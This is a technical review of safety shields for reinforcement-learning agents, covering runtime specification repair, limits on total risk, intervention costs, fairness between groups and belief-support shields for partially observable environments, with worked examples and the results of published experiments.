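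Some controllers handle violated assumptions without rewriting the specification. According to the overview in *INPROVF* (2025), some maintain their safety rules during a temporary violation, and others tolerate a fixed number of violations in a row if violation-free intervals separate these runs. *Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications* repairs in the opposite direction, by adding assumptions until an unrealizable specification becomes realizable. This helps an engineer at the design stage, but not when the environment has just broken an assumption.

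### Guarantees before, during and after a repair

Until the environment violates an assumption, the shield enforces the one-step rules and keeps the run in the winning region. No theorem applies from then until the new shield is installed. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues acknowledge that the exchange between the repair program and Spectra can become slow when specifications are large or repairs are frequent. A simulation can pause during the repair, but the water in a real mine would keep rising.

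They state a theorem that, after the repair, the new assumptions permit the observed run and the new specification is realizable. By the same theorem, any environment behaviour that satisfied the old assumptions satisfies the new ones, and any behaviour that met the old guarantees meets the new ones. The theorem relies on the repair procedure of Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues (2023). *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers* reports that this procedure found a realizable specification in almost all of the paper's benchmark cases.

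Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues also conclude that the new winning region contains the current state, so the agent is never stuck after a repair. This does not follow from the four parts, because realizability concerns runs from the initial state. For example, a submarine that rises 4 units of depth per step and uses one unit of oxygen per step needs 23 steps to surface from a depth of 92. If oxygen consumption doubles when it has 30 units left, it needs 46 units and will run out before it surfaces. "Never run out of oxygen" is still realizable from the initial state, since a submarine can stay in shallow water, so a repair can satisfy all four parts even when the submarine can no longer be saved.

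### The experiments

In the Minepump experiment, electricity prices vary and the agent pays for pumping, for switching the pump and for high water. The agents trained for 200,000 steps in a mine where methane and high water never coincided, then moved to one where they could. Most used DQN, a standard deep learning algorithm that estimates the value of each action. Two others, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, maximise reward subject to a limit on violations but have no shield. The comparison also includes two fixed controllers that Spectra computed without learning. An episode counts as a success if the pump follows the methane rule and the weakened flood rule throughout.

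| Controller in the changed mine | Average reward | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| DQN, shield for only one of the two rules (two versions) | −669 and −814 | 0% |
| DQN, shield for both rules that allows any action when stuck | −747 | 0% |
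| CPO | −780 | 1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −691 | 1% |
| DQN with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |

Only the adaptive shield and the fixed controller for the repaired specification followed the rules, and the agent with the adaptive shield earned much more reward than the controller because it could choose when to pump. The shield that allowed any action when stuck kept the agent in the winning region 99 per cent of the time, but the agent still broke the methane rule in every episode. The experiment did not include a shield built from the repaired specification in advance, so it cannot show whether repairing at runtime reduces reward.

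The Seaquest experiment did include one. In this Atari game, a submarine rescues divers and must surface for oxygen. The shield's model assumed that the submarine used one unit of oxygen per step from a full tank of 64. In the test, consumption doubled once the level fell to 48. The remaining 48 units were just enough to surface from the maximum depth of 92, so the experiment did not test the case in which a repair comes too late.

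With the original shield, the submarine ran out of oxygen in almost every test episode. It never did with the adaptive shield, or with the shield repaired in advance by a designer who knew of the change. The average reward was 59 with the adaptive shield and 76 with the one repaired in advance, but with only five training runs each and standard errors of 20 and 14, this difference could easily be chance. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also kept the submarine supplied with oxygen, but they earned only about 20.

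These results are good evidence for safety after a repair, but they provide little evidence about liveness. The measure of success in Seaquest covers only oxygen because, as Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues note, the shield cannot enforce the goal of reaching divers. In Minepump, the one-step rules already produce the behavior that the liveness goal is meant to ensure. Whenever the water is high and there is no methane for two steps, they force two steps of pumping, which lowers the water.

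### Can the shield repair away what its designers wanted?

A shield that rewrites its own specification may end up guaranteeing less than its designers intended, and the theorem does not rule this out. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, point out that a specification with no assumptions and no guarantees formally counts as a valid repair. Repairs also only weaken the guarantees, so a goal the shield has dropped does not return when conditions improve.

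Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues answer that the old guarantees may already have lapsed when a repair begins, and that the program weakens goals only if the system can no longer meet them all. It tries small changes first and would delete everything only if all lesser repairs failed. It also writes a readable log of each change. In Seaquest, the log shows that the program removed the goals of rescuing divers at the two greatest depths. The specification assumes that once fast oxygen consumption starts, it never ends. A full tank then lasts 32 steps, but a round trip to even the shallower of these two depths takes 34, so dropping the goals was reasonable. However, the log describes a repair already made, so engineers can review the change but not veto it.

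The claim that repairs are minimal is weaker, because the adaptive shield relies on Buckworth and colleagues' procedure, which Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel show stops at the first repair that works. In one benchmark, a controller grants two devices access to a shared data bus, assuming that nobody ever locks the bus. When somebody locked it, the procedure deleted both this assumption and the rule that no device gets access to a locked bus. It could have kept every guarantee by assuming instead that the bus always becomes available again.

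The new algorithm compares many repairs. It selects for stronger guarantees and, where these are equal, stronger assumptions, because weakening an assumption more than the evidence requires can force an unnecessary loss of guarantees later. In all five benchmarks, its result was better by this standard than simply deleting rules.

Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel report that their repair of Minepump preserves all the original guarantees, but the specification they print has a dangerous loophole. It lets the pump run after methane if methane and high water are both present when it runs. It also assumes that the two never coincide while the pump is on, which the controller can violate by switching the pump on. If the controller leaves the pump off and the methane then clears, the flood rule requires the pump to be on in the next step and the methane rule requires it to be off. The controller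 can therefore "win" only by pumping in methane, which is likely to cause an explosion. As with the jammed door, this breaks the assumption and frees the controller from every later obligation.

Logic alone also cannot determine which rule should give way, because the flood rule and the methane rule have the same form. Only someone who knows what methane does can rank them. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel therefore argue that a person should choose between such repairs, and leave methods for setting priorities to future work. Their algorithm examined more than 4,500 specifications for Minepump, which has three variables, and they consider it too slow to use while a system is running. They suggest computing repairs in advance for failures that engineers can anticipate. This would give people time to check each repair, but it would not help with unforeseen failures.

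## Objectives measured over a whole run: total risk, intervention cost and group fairness

Suppose a drone has to fly for four steps with a total crash risk of at most 0.1. In each step it can choose action A, which is safe, or action B, which is faster but causes a crash with probability 0.06. Using B once stays within the limit, but using it twice raises the total risk to 1 − 0.94² ≈ 0.116, which exceeds the limit. Using B in all four steps raises the total risk to 1 − 0.94⁴ ≈ 0.22.

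A threshold shield still allows B at every step, because the drone could always choose A for the rest of the flight, which would keep the remaining risk at 0.06. As with liveness, no single action breaks the requirement, so it isn't obvious when the shield should intervene.

### Three ways to treat past risk

Koenighofer and colleagues use an example of this kind to set out three design choices. If the drone has already taken B once and survived, the shield can:

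- allow B again, because the drone can still keep the risk of the remaining steps within the limit
- allow B only if the drone has not used it before
- forbid B regardless of what the drone did before.

Koenighofer and colleagues choose to allow B again, as a threshold shield does, because this follows the logic of the safety game. Allowing B only once keeps the total within the limit, but shields that do this tend to be conservative and hard to compute. They also block actions because of dangers the drone has already escaped. Forbidding B altogether works in this example, but in other models the same rule can block every action even though safe policies exist.

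The right choice depends on what the limit is for. A risk the drone has survived can no longer harm it. But an operator who launches a thousand drones and accepts a hundred crashes will lose about 220 of them if the shield ignores past risk.

Limits on total risk also need an end point. A drone with a crash risk of 0.001 per step has a 63 per cent chance of crashing within 1,000 steps, and over an unlimited time it will almost certainly crash. Designers therefore often set a finite horizon, such as the length of the mission or the life of the battery. When a shielded agent has imperfect perception, its probability of staying safe similarly falls as the run gets longer.

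### Why two safe shields can be unsafe together

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the total probability of failure and allow every policy that respects that limit.

In the counterexample, the wind carries a drone left or right with probability 0.5 each. On either side, the drone can choose a safe action or a risky one that always causes a crash, and the limit on the total crash probability is 0.5. A policy that takes the risky action only on the left or only on the right meets the limit, but one that takes it on both sides always crashes.

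When the drone is on the left, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. If the shield allows the risky action on both sides, the crash probability can reach 1. If it forbids the action on either side, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

The fork also shows why the union of two safe shields can be unsafe. One shield allows the risky action only on the left and the other only on the right, so their union allows it on both sides, which can make the total risk too high. This can't happen in a safety game, where each run is safe or unsafe by itself. Total risk is a sum over mutually exclusive runs, so it can't be determined from any single run.

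Heck and colleagues first describe two simple shields that fill this gap with an assumption. The optimistic shield acts as though the agent had behaved as safely as possible on every branch it did not take. It keeps a running total of the extra risk along the current path:

Σₖ Pr(hₖ) × (Q(sₖ, dₖ) − V(sₖ)).

Here V(sₖ) is the lowest achievable crash probability from the state at step k, Q(sₖ, dₖ) is the lowest achievable crash probability after the choice dₖ, and Pr(hₖ) is the probability of reaching that point. The shield allows a choice if the total stays at or below the limit minus V at the starting state.

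In the four-step flight, the first use of B adds 0.06. The second would add 0.94 × 0.06 ≈ 0.056 and bring the total to about 0.116, so the shield blocks it. But at the fork, the risky action adds 0.5 whichever side the drone is on, so the shield allows it on both sides. The optimistic shield allows every policy that meets the limit, but also some that do not.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent behaved as dangerously as possible on the other branches. It allows risks only after the agent has been cautious enough on the current path to offset that assumed danger. It guarantees that the limit is respected, but in the experiments it was no more permissive than a classical shield, which permits only the safest actions.

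### Building a safe shield from single histories

To find something between these extremes, Heck and colleagues build a shield from a log of the agent's behaviour. Each entry consists of a history, meaning the states and choices so far, and the choice the agent wants to make next. The procedure starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then repeats these steps:

1. Take the next entry from the log.
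2. Provisionally allow its choice, along with the earlier choices that lead to this point.
3. Compute the crash probability of the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would allow.
4. Keep the addition if this probability is within the limit, and discard it otherwise.

The shield is therefore safe at every stage, but the result depends on the order of the log entries. At the fork, the procedure accepts whichever risky action comes first in the log and rejects the other. A pointless risk early in the log can use up the allowance for a valuable one later, so Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the entries through another shield first.

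As the log grows, the shield converges to a saturated one, which cannot allow anything more without breaking the limit. Most models have many saturated shields. If policies may randomise, even the fork has infinitely many, since a shield can allow the risky action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, for any p between 0 and 1.

The shield can also become more permissive while the agent is running. It blocks a new risky choice the first time, checks it after the episode and, if it fits within the limit, allows it from the next episode on. The delay is essential because immediate updates would permit the risky action on whichever side the drone went, so every flight could end in a crash.

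Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor, two drone deliveries and a power management problem, using greedy, cautious and random agents. The results below are for the smaller drone delivery, with a limit of 0.2 and a greedy agent, which ignores safety. The threshold shield in this comparison restricts how much each action may raise the risk.

| Shield | Crash probability | Share of choices allowed |
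|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% |
| Classical (safest actions only) | 0.000 | 21% |
| Threshold | 0.240 | 100% |
| Built during operation | 0.160 | 54% |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 66% |
| Built from a log, ignoring history | 0.054 | 24% |

In many of the tests, the threshold shield behaved like either the classical shield or no shield. It did better in a few cases. In the larger drone delivery problem, which has 87,000 states, it allowed 92 per cent of the greedy agent's choices at a crash probability of 0.139, while the shield built from a log allowed 74 per cent.

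The constructed shields need a lot of data, because a choice permitted after one history isn't automatically permitted after another. In most cases, they came close to their best performance after 40,000 steps. With the random agent in the smaller drone delivery problem, they allowed barely more choices than the classical shield, probably because it rarely repeats the same history. Ignoring history helped there, and in the power management problem it let the random agent make all its choices within a limit of 0.2.

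The method also needs an exact model of the environment. It guarantees a limit on the probability of a crash in each episode, so any one episode may still end in a crash, and an agent that flies many episodes will accumulate crashes.

### Risk budgets without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes ProSh ("Probabilistic Shielding via Risk Augmentation"), a method that needs no model. It is for problems in which each action can incur a cost and the expected total cost must stay below a limit. Later costs count for less, as later rewards do.

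ProSh adds to the state a risk budget, the expected cost the agent may still incur. At each step, the policy proposes a probability for every action and a budget to carry forward if the agent takes that action. The shield first raises each proposed budget to at least the lowest cost achievable after the action. If the discounted average of these budgets then exceeds the current budget, the shield moves probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost until the two are equal. The cost estimates come from a critic, a neural network that learns them from experience.

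This approach can find policies that a stricter shield would rule out. Suppose each run consists of one choice between two actions. The first has a cost of 1 and a reward of 1, the other has no cost and no reward, and expected cost may not exceed 0.5. The best policy takes each action with probability 0.5. Its expected cost is 0.5, but half of its runs have a cost of 1. A shield that held every run to the limit would have to block the first action.

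ProSh also uses the budget to handle the random fork. After a chance event, it gives every possible next state the same allowance above that state's lowest achievable cost. If a crash costs 1 and the starting budget is 0.5, the drone has a budget of 0.5 on either side of the fork and may take the risky action there with probability 0.5. The total crash probability is then 0.5, as required.

However, the drone cannot spend the whole allowance on the left, even if the risky action brings a reward only there. For this reason, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' proof that ProSh can reach the best reward covers only deterministic environments, which have no such forks. They suggest that a future version could learn to divide the allowance between the possible next states.

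Their safety theorem covers random environments too. If the starting budget is large enough for the critic's lowest estimate, the expected cost is at most

starting budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

where Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions and γ is the discount factor for costs. This bound holds during training, but it can be very loose. With Δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it allows an excess of 20, whereas the limits in the experiments were 5 and 10. The critic's largest error is also usually unknown in a continuous environment, so the practical case for ProSh rests mainly on tests.

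The tests covered six simulated robot tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with three training runs per method. In two tasks that required moving fast but below a speed limit, ProSh kept the cost within its limit throughout training. In two tasks that required circling inside a boundary, the cost stayed within the limit after the first few steps. In the two hardest tasks, which required steering around hazards to a goal, the average cost stayed below the limit, but the spread between runs extended above it.

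PPO-Saute, an earlier method that tracks a remaining safety budget, was also safe. It earned more reward than ProSh in one of the speed tasks, less in the circling tasks and almost none in the hazard tasks. The other four methods exceeded the cost limit in most tasks, although two of them earned more reward than ProSh in the hazard tasks.

### Putting a price on intervention

Some requirements are matters of degree. A traffic light controller should keep queues short, but no particular queue length amounts to a failure, and overruling a good controller too often can make traffic worse. Avni, Bloem and colleagues (2019), in *Run-time optimization for learned controllers through quantitative games*, therefore assign a cost to bad behaviour and another to each intervention. The shield minimises

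λ × (average intervention cost) + (1 − λ) × (average behaviour cost),

where both averages run over an infinite time and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative price of intervening.

In the main example, the model of a junction records the number of cars waiting in each of four directions, up to a maximum. The behaviour cost is the difference between the number of cars on the north–south road and on the east–west road. The intervention cost is 1 whenever the shield changes the light the controller chose.

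A program computes the shield by solving a game with three participants. The controller picks a light to make the total cost as high as possible, the shield keeps or changes that light, and chance determines which cars arrive. The best shield depends only on the current state of the game, so it can be stored as a table. For one junction, the table has 2,592 entries and takes up about 60 kilobytes, compared with about 3 megabytes for the controller. Computing it took minutes, although no known algorithm solves every such game in polynomial time.

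Because the game treats the controller as an adversary, the shield's bound on average cost holds for every controller. But the bound is on an expected value and holds only for the simplified model of the junction. An average over infinite time is also not affected by any finite number of mistakes. A controller that blocks a road for the first week and then works perfectly has the same long-run average as one that works perfectly from the start.

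Avni and colleagues ran the shields in a traffic simulator with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. When the penalty for intervening was low, the shield changed the lights often and total waiting time rose, because its simple rules worked less well than the controller. With λ = 0.4, the shield reduced waiting times even in the traffic conditions the controller had trained for. When λ was about 0.5 or higher, the shield never intervened. For most values of λ, it changed well under 10 per cent of the controller's decisions.

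The shields helped more when conditions differed from training. With rush-hour traffic and a shield that gave priority to the busier road, waiting times fell for most values of λ below 0.7. In another test, a poorly trained controller worked well for half of the simulation, then left the main road on red indefinitely, which is a liveness failure. A shield designed only to balance the queues got traffic moving again with 20 changes in total. The penalty for long queues determined when the shield stepped in.

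Later work adds quantitative costs to other constructions. *Quantitative Strategy Templates* (2025) extends strategy templates to long-run averages and to energy objectives, which require that a store such as a battery never run out. *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (2020) makes the specification an absolute requirement and penalizes only departures from a learned controller's advice. Fairness shields make the same division between requirement and penalty.

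### Fairness between groups of people

Bias against a group shows up only in the pattern of many decisions, so a bank's rejection of one applicant does not by itself amount to group discrimination. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) consider a classifier that recommends accepting or rejecting people who arrive one at a time from two groups, a and b. For each person, the shield receives the group, the recommendation and the cost of overruling it, then makes the final decision.

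The simplest measure of bias is demographic parity, the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates:

| (accepted from a) / (applicants from a) − (accepted from b) / (applicants from b) |.

If no one from one of the groups has applied, the difference counts as zero. Equal opportunity is the same measure restricted to people who qualify, such as borrowers who would repay. The shield must ensure that the chosen measure is at or below a threshold κ after T decisions, while minimizing the expected cost of overruling the classifier.

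A dynamic program finds this shield by working backwards from the last decision. Let v(h) be the lowest expected future cost after a history h. If h contains all T decisions, v(h) is 0 when the bias is at most κ and infinite otherwise. For a shorter history,

v(h) = Σₓ θ(x) × min { v(h, x, follow), c + v(h, x, overrule) }.

The sum runs over every possible combination x of group, recommendation and overruling cost c for the next applicant, and θ(x) is the probability of x. For each x, the shield takes whichever of the two options has the lower cost.

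Suppose there are only two applicants, each equally likely to come from either group and to receive either recommendation, and changing a recommendation costs 1. If κ is below 1, two applicants from different groups must receive the same decision. The shield follows the first recommendation. It has to change the second only if the applicants come from different groups and their recommendations differ, which happens with probability 1/4, so the expected cost is 1/4.

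The infinite values act like the marks in a safety game. If some possible next applicant would leave the shield with only options of infinite value, the present history also has infinite value, and the shield avoids it. The threshold therefore holds on every run. A limit on total risk cannot guarantee this, but a limit on bias can, because the bias after T decisions is determined by a single run. "The bias is at most κ after 100 decisions" is a safety property, because any violation is visible at the hundredth decision.

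The minimal cost, by contrast, is only an expected value and depends on θ. If the estimate of θ is wrong, the shield may overrule the classifier more often than necessary, but the result is still fair by the chosen measure.

The value depends only on a few counts, not on the order of decisions. For demographic parity, these are the numbers of applicants and acceptances in each group. With 100 decisions, the four counts have about 4.6 million possible combinations. If every change costs the same, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of applicants and decisions. Computing such a shield took about one second.

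A guarantee that holds for every run can force the shield to make odd decisions in unlikely runs. If the first 99 of 100 applicants come from group a and the last from group b, group b's acceptance rate will be either 0 or 1. With κ = 0.1, the shield must have accepted either at most 10 per cent of group a or at least 90 per cent, however qualified they were. Accepting everybody or rejecting everybody always satisfies demographic parity, so a fair shield always exists.

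### What fairness costs in practice

The experiments used four standard datasets: Adult (income), COMPAS (reoffending), German Credit and Bank Marketing. The groups differed in race, gender or age. Cano and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier, four of them with methods meant to reduce bias, and tested thresholds from 0.05 to 0.2.

Without a shield, the classifiers exceeded the demographic parity threshold in 44 per cent of runs of 100 decisions and the equal opportunity threshold in 65 per cent of runs of 75 decisions. With a shield, they never exceeded either threshold. Training a classifier to be fair on average evidently does not make short sequences of its decisions fair.

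With a threshold of 0.1, the average loss of accuracy under demographic parity was below 9 per cent for every classifier and dataset, and usually below 3 per cent. Equal opportunity could reduce accuracy much more. The loss was 2 to 3 per cent on the bank data, but 52 to 60 per cent on German Credit, which is too high for practical use. Equal opportunity also requires the shield to learn afterwards whether each person qualified, but a bank rarely finds out whether someone it turned down would have repaid a loan.

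An institution may have to pass a fairness check every quarter on all its decisions so far. Restarting the same shield each quarter does not guarantee that it will pass. Suppose the first quarter brings 1 applicant from group a and 99 from group b, and the shield rejects them all. The second brings 99 from a and 1 from b, and the shield accepts them all. Each quarter is fair by itself, since both groups have the same acceptance rate, but overall the shield has accepted 99 per cent of group a and 1 per cent of group b.

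Cano and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is a fixed shield, which can keep both groups' acceptance rates within the same narrow band in every period and therefore overall. The second is a shield that a program recomputes at the start of each period, taking all earlier decisions into account. Both guarantees hold only if enough people from each group apply. For example, a band of width 0.1 requires at least 10 applicants from each group in every period. Either shield may stop intervening altogether when its condition fails.

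In tests with ten periods of 50 decisions, the recomputed shield met the threshold in every run for both measures, although its condition held in only about half of the runs for equal opportunity. The shield with the fixed band met the threshold in 83 per cent of runs for demographic parity and 56 per cent for equal opportunity. Reusing the original shield met it in 96 and 100 per cent of runs respectively, even though no run met the condition for that shield's guarantee, equal numbers from both groups in every period.

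All these calculations assume that the mix of applicants stays the same. Decisions can change that mix, for instance when people from a group with many rejections stop applying. Cano and colleagues note that the dynamic program could use probabilities that depend on past decisions, but they leave this to future work.

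## Shielding on the set of possible states: belief-support shields for POMDPs

Suppose a robot is in one of two corridors that look alike. In corridor A, the exit is ahead and a staircase is behind, and in corridor B these are swapped. Moving forward is safe in A but causes a fall in B. The shields described so far all work only if the current state is known, and this robot cannot tell which corridor it is in.

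The robot can also stay where it is and look around with a camera. In A, each look shows a red sign with probability 0.5 and a bare wall otherwise. In B, each look shows a blue sign with probability 0.1 and a bare wall otherwise.

A shield for this robot can keep a list of the states the robot might be in and check each action against every state on it. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) combined such a shield with deep reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before for partially observed environments.

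### POMDPs, beliefs and belief supports

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state. In state s, it receives observation z with probability O(z | s). Several states can produce the same observation, so the agent may need its whole history of actions and observations to choose well.

A belief is a probability distribution over the possible current states, given this history. If the agent takes action a and then observes z, Bayes' rule turns its belief b into a new belief b′:

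b′(s′) = O(z | s′) × Σₛ b(s) × P(s, a, s′) / c,

where c rescales the values so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 for each corridor, looks once and sees a bare wall. Before rescaling, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for A and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for B. Rescaling gives a new belief of about 0.36 for A and 0.64 for B. After ten bare walls in a row, the probability of A is only about 0.003, because in A a red sign would almost certainly have appeared by then.

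The belief support is the set of states with probability above zero. After ten bare walls it is still {A, B}, since A remains possible. A single red sign reduces it to {A}.

There are infinitely many beliefs, which makes planning very hard. Finding the policy with the highest expected reward is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it for every POMDP, even with a complete model. It is easier to handle a reach-avoid specification, which requires the agent to reach certain states with probability 1 and enter certain others with probability 0. An algorithm can always determine whether some policy satisfies such a specification, but the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

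### Why the probabilities do not matter

A belief is winning if some policy meets the reach-avoid specification from it. The shield relies on the fact that whether a belief is winning depends only on its support. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) uses this result to reduce the infinite set of beliefs to a finite one.

To see why, take any policy that chooses actions from the history. Its probability of reaching the staircase from belief b is a weighted average,

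Pr(staircase from b) = Σₛ b(s) × Pr(staircase from s).

This average is 0 only if the probability is 0 from every state in the support. Similarly, the probability of reaching the exit is 1 only if it is 1 from every state in the support. Neither condition depends on the weights as long as they stay positive, so a policy that wins from one belief also wins from every other belief with the same support.

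The argument fails for a limit on risk, such as 0.05. Moving forward carries a risk of 0.5 if both corridors are equally likely, but only 0.01 if corridor A has probability 0.99. Both beliefs have the same support, so the shield cannot enforce such a limit from the support alone.

The same average shows that every non-empty subset of a winning support is also winning, because the same policy works, but the union of two winning supports may not be. The robot wins from {A} by going forward and from {B} by going back, but it wins from {A, B} only because it can look first. If the camera breaks, {A} and {B} are still winning but {A, B} is not, so a shield that checked the possible states one at a time would wrongly accept {A, B}.

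### What the shield allows

To update the support, the shield needs to know only which transitions and observations are possible. If B is the current support, then after action a and observation z the new support is

B′ = {s′ : P(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0}.

In words, the shield lists every state the action could lead to, then deletes those that could not have produced the observation. The winning region is now a set of supports. An action is allowed if, whatever the agent observes next, the new support is in the winning region. In the example, this gives:

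| Possible corridors | Forward | Back | Look |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | blocked | blocked | allowed |
| A only | allowed | blocked | allowed |
| B only | blocked | allowed | allowed |

The shield blocks "forward" while both corridors are possible and allows it as soon as a red sign rules out B. It still blocks "back" after ten bare walls, although the robot is then in B with about 99.7 per cent probability. A guarantee with probability 1 requires this caution, but it can rule out useful actions when the remaining doubt is tiny.

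### Reaching the goal with a fair policy

If the specification only requires the agent to avoid certain states, any policy that follows the shield satisfies it. Each support in the winning region must then have at least one action that keeps the agent inside the region.

For a reach-avoid specification, the shield also keeps the robot out of dead ends, such as a storeroom that is safe but locks behind it. Junges and colleagues call a region productive if every support in it has a path to the goal that uses only allowed actions.

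The shield does not force the agent to follow this path, so the robot could keep looking around forever. Guaranteeing that the robot reaches the goal therefore requires assuming that the agent's policy is fair, meaning that in any situation that recurs infinitely often, the policy takes every allowed action infinitely often. Junges and colleagues prove that every fair policy that follows the shield reaches the goal with probability 1. The idea is that there are finitely many supports, and a fair policy keeps trying the actions that lead from them to the goal.

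An agent that gives every allowed action a fixed positive probability is fair, and many learning algorithms explore this way. A trained agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value is generally not fair and could get caught in a loop. Strategy templates make useful actions more likely the longer the agent goes without taking them.

Like the almost-sure version of STARs, the theorem sets no time limit. Carr, Junges and colleagues point out that a designer can also compute shields for reach-avoid specifications that limit the number of steps.

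### What the model has to get right

The designer doesn't need to know the rewards or the exact probabilities. For a reach-avoid specification, the model must contain exactly the transitions that are possible in reality. For avoidance alone, Carr, Junges and colleagues show that the model may also contain transitions that never happen, as long as it includes every possible one.

As with other shields, a transition missing from the model voids the guarantee, but here the error can also persist. If the model omits a slippery floor, the robot could slip into a state outside the shield's set of possible states, and the shield would then base every later decision on a wrong support.

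An extra transition in the model can only make an avoidance shield more cautious, because it adds possible states to the list. But it can invalidate the guarantee of reaching the goal. Suppose the model assumes that a jammed door sometimes opens when the robot pushes it, but it never actually does. The shield may then let the robot enter a room whose only way out is that door. The robot will stay safe, but it will keep pushing the door and never reach a goal outside the room.

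The method also needs observations that rule out states. If a noisy sensor can give any reading in any state, the support never shrinks, and the shield may block nearly everything.

### Finding the winning region

A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports, one for each non-empty set of states. The number is smaller if some states never produce the same observation, but a 37-state maze that Junges and colleagues used as a test model still has 1.1 billion supports.

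Their algorithm avoids listing the supports. It describes the POMDP as a logical formula and uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true, to find winning policies:

1. Start with a region that contains only the goal.
2. Ask the solver for a simple policy that wins from at least one support not yet in the region. The simplest kind chooses its action from the current observation alone.
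3. Add the new winning supports to the region. Later policies may switch to the policy just found, as a shortcut.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the solver finds nothing new.

Simple policies are easier to find. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, 2015) showed that deciding whether a policy based only on the current observation exists is NP-complete, and used a solver to search for such policies and for others with a small memory. But a single simple policy is often not enough. In one small maze, three passages that look the same lead down from a hallway. The middle passage ends at the goal, and the other two end in traps. An agent in an outer passage has to go up to the hallway, walk to the middle and go down, so it needs opposite actions for the same observation. With the shortcuts, once the solver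 has a policy that wins from the hallway, the agent only has to go up and switch to it.

Because every subset of a winning support is winning, the program needs to store only the largest ones. The algorithm finished within 13 minutes on all 12 test models, including one with 816 states and about 8 × 10²⁵ supports. A standard model checker, which analysed the full set of supports, finished only three of them within the limits of 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory.

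The algorithm can stop before it has found the whole winning region, in which case the shield is safe but conservative. Junges and colleagues report that this did not happen on their benchmarks. To guarantee that it never happens, the solver would have to search for policies with much more memory, which brings back the exponential complexity.

### Experiments with learning agents

Carr, Junges and colleagues tested the shield in six grid environments. In Obstacle, an agent moves through a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each step takes it. In Refuel, a rover with noisy readings of its position and battery level must reach the opposite corner without running out of energy. In Avoid and Evade, the agent must reach a goal without being caught by other robots, and in Intercept it must catch a robot before the robot escapes. In Rocks, the agent collects valuable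 rocks but must test them first because some are dangerous. The models had between 37 and 5,976 states, and computing each shield took between 2 and 167 seconds.

The table shows the results for REINFORCE, one of the five deep learning algorithms tested, which updates its policy after complete episodes. The numbers are averages over the six environments, with 5,000 training episodes and at most one violation per episode.

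| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theorem because the shields used correct models, so the experiments are more informative about learning. In Obstacle, an agent moving at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps. The shielded learner therefore found the reward much more often and learned faster.

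Part of this advantage could come from the support, the list of possible states, which summarises the agent's history. The researchers therefore also gave agents the support as an extra input, with and without the shield. This helped, but less than the shield did. In Obstacle, a shielded agent that received only the raw observations far outperformed an unshielded one that received the observations, the support and the shield's list of allowed actions. The unshielded agent still had to learn from accidents which actions to avoid.

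After two steps in Obstacle, one unshielded agent could have been in any of several cells, and it estimated that going south had the highest value. South was a good choice from some of those cells but risked a collision from others. The agent went south twice and hit an obstacle. The shield would have blocked such a move.

The shield helped much less in Evade. An agent that moved at random reached the goal in about 1 per cent of episodes without the shield and 8 per cent with it, so rewards were still rare. The shield also rarely restricted the agent, and the collisions it prevented were very unlikely anyway. In Refuel, the shield worsened performance when episodes were very short. An unshielded agent often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery, while the shielded agent turned back to recharge and ran out of time.

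The last two rows of the table show agents that trained with the shield for 1,000 episodes and then continued without it. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield was active fell slowly from 1 to 0, so the agent experienced the consequences of a few bad actions while the shield still prevented most of them. This method suits environments where violations are tolerable, because no formal guarantee applies to the agent once the shield is off.

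### Dividing a large model

The main obstacle to using these shields is the size of the model. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) addresses this by dividing the model into parts. The paper uses the shield with a planner instead of a learner. At each step, the planner simulates thousands of possible futures from the current belief and picks the action with the best average result. The shield removes unsafe actions either from the next step only or from every simulated step. Shielding every simulated step generally gave higher rewards, because the planner did not base its estimates on futures that the shield would prevent.

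For a building with four rooms, their program computes a winning region for each room separately. It starts with the room that contains the goal, then uses the winning cells at that room's entrances as goals for the neighbouring rooms, and so on. The combined region is always correct, but it can be smaller than the region computed for the whole building at once. In one example, each move takes the robot one cell or, with probability 0.2, two cells. From a cell just inside a doorway, the robot can win only by stepping back into the previous room and retrying until it moves two cells. The program never marks that cell as winning because the calculation for each of the two rooms depends on the result for the other.

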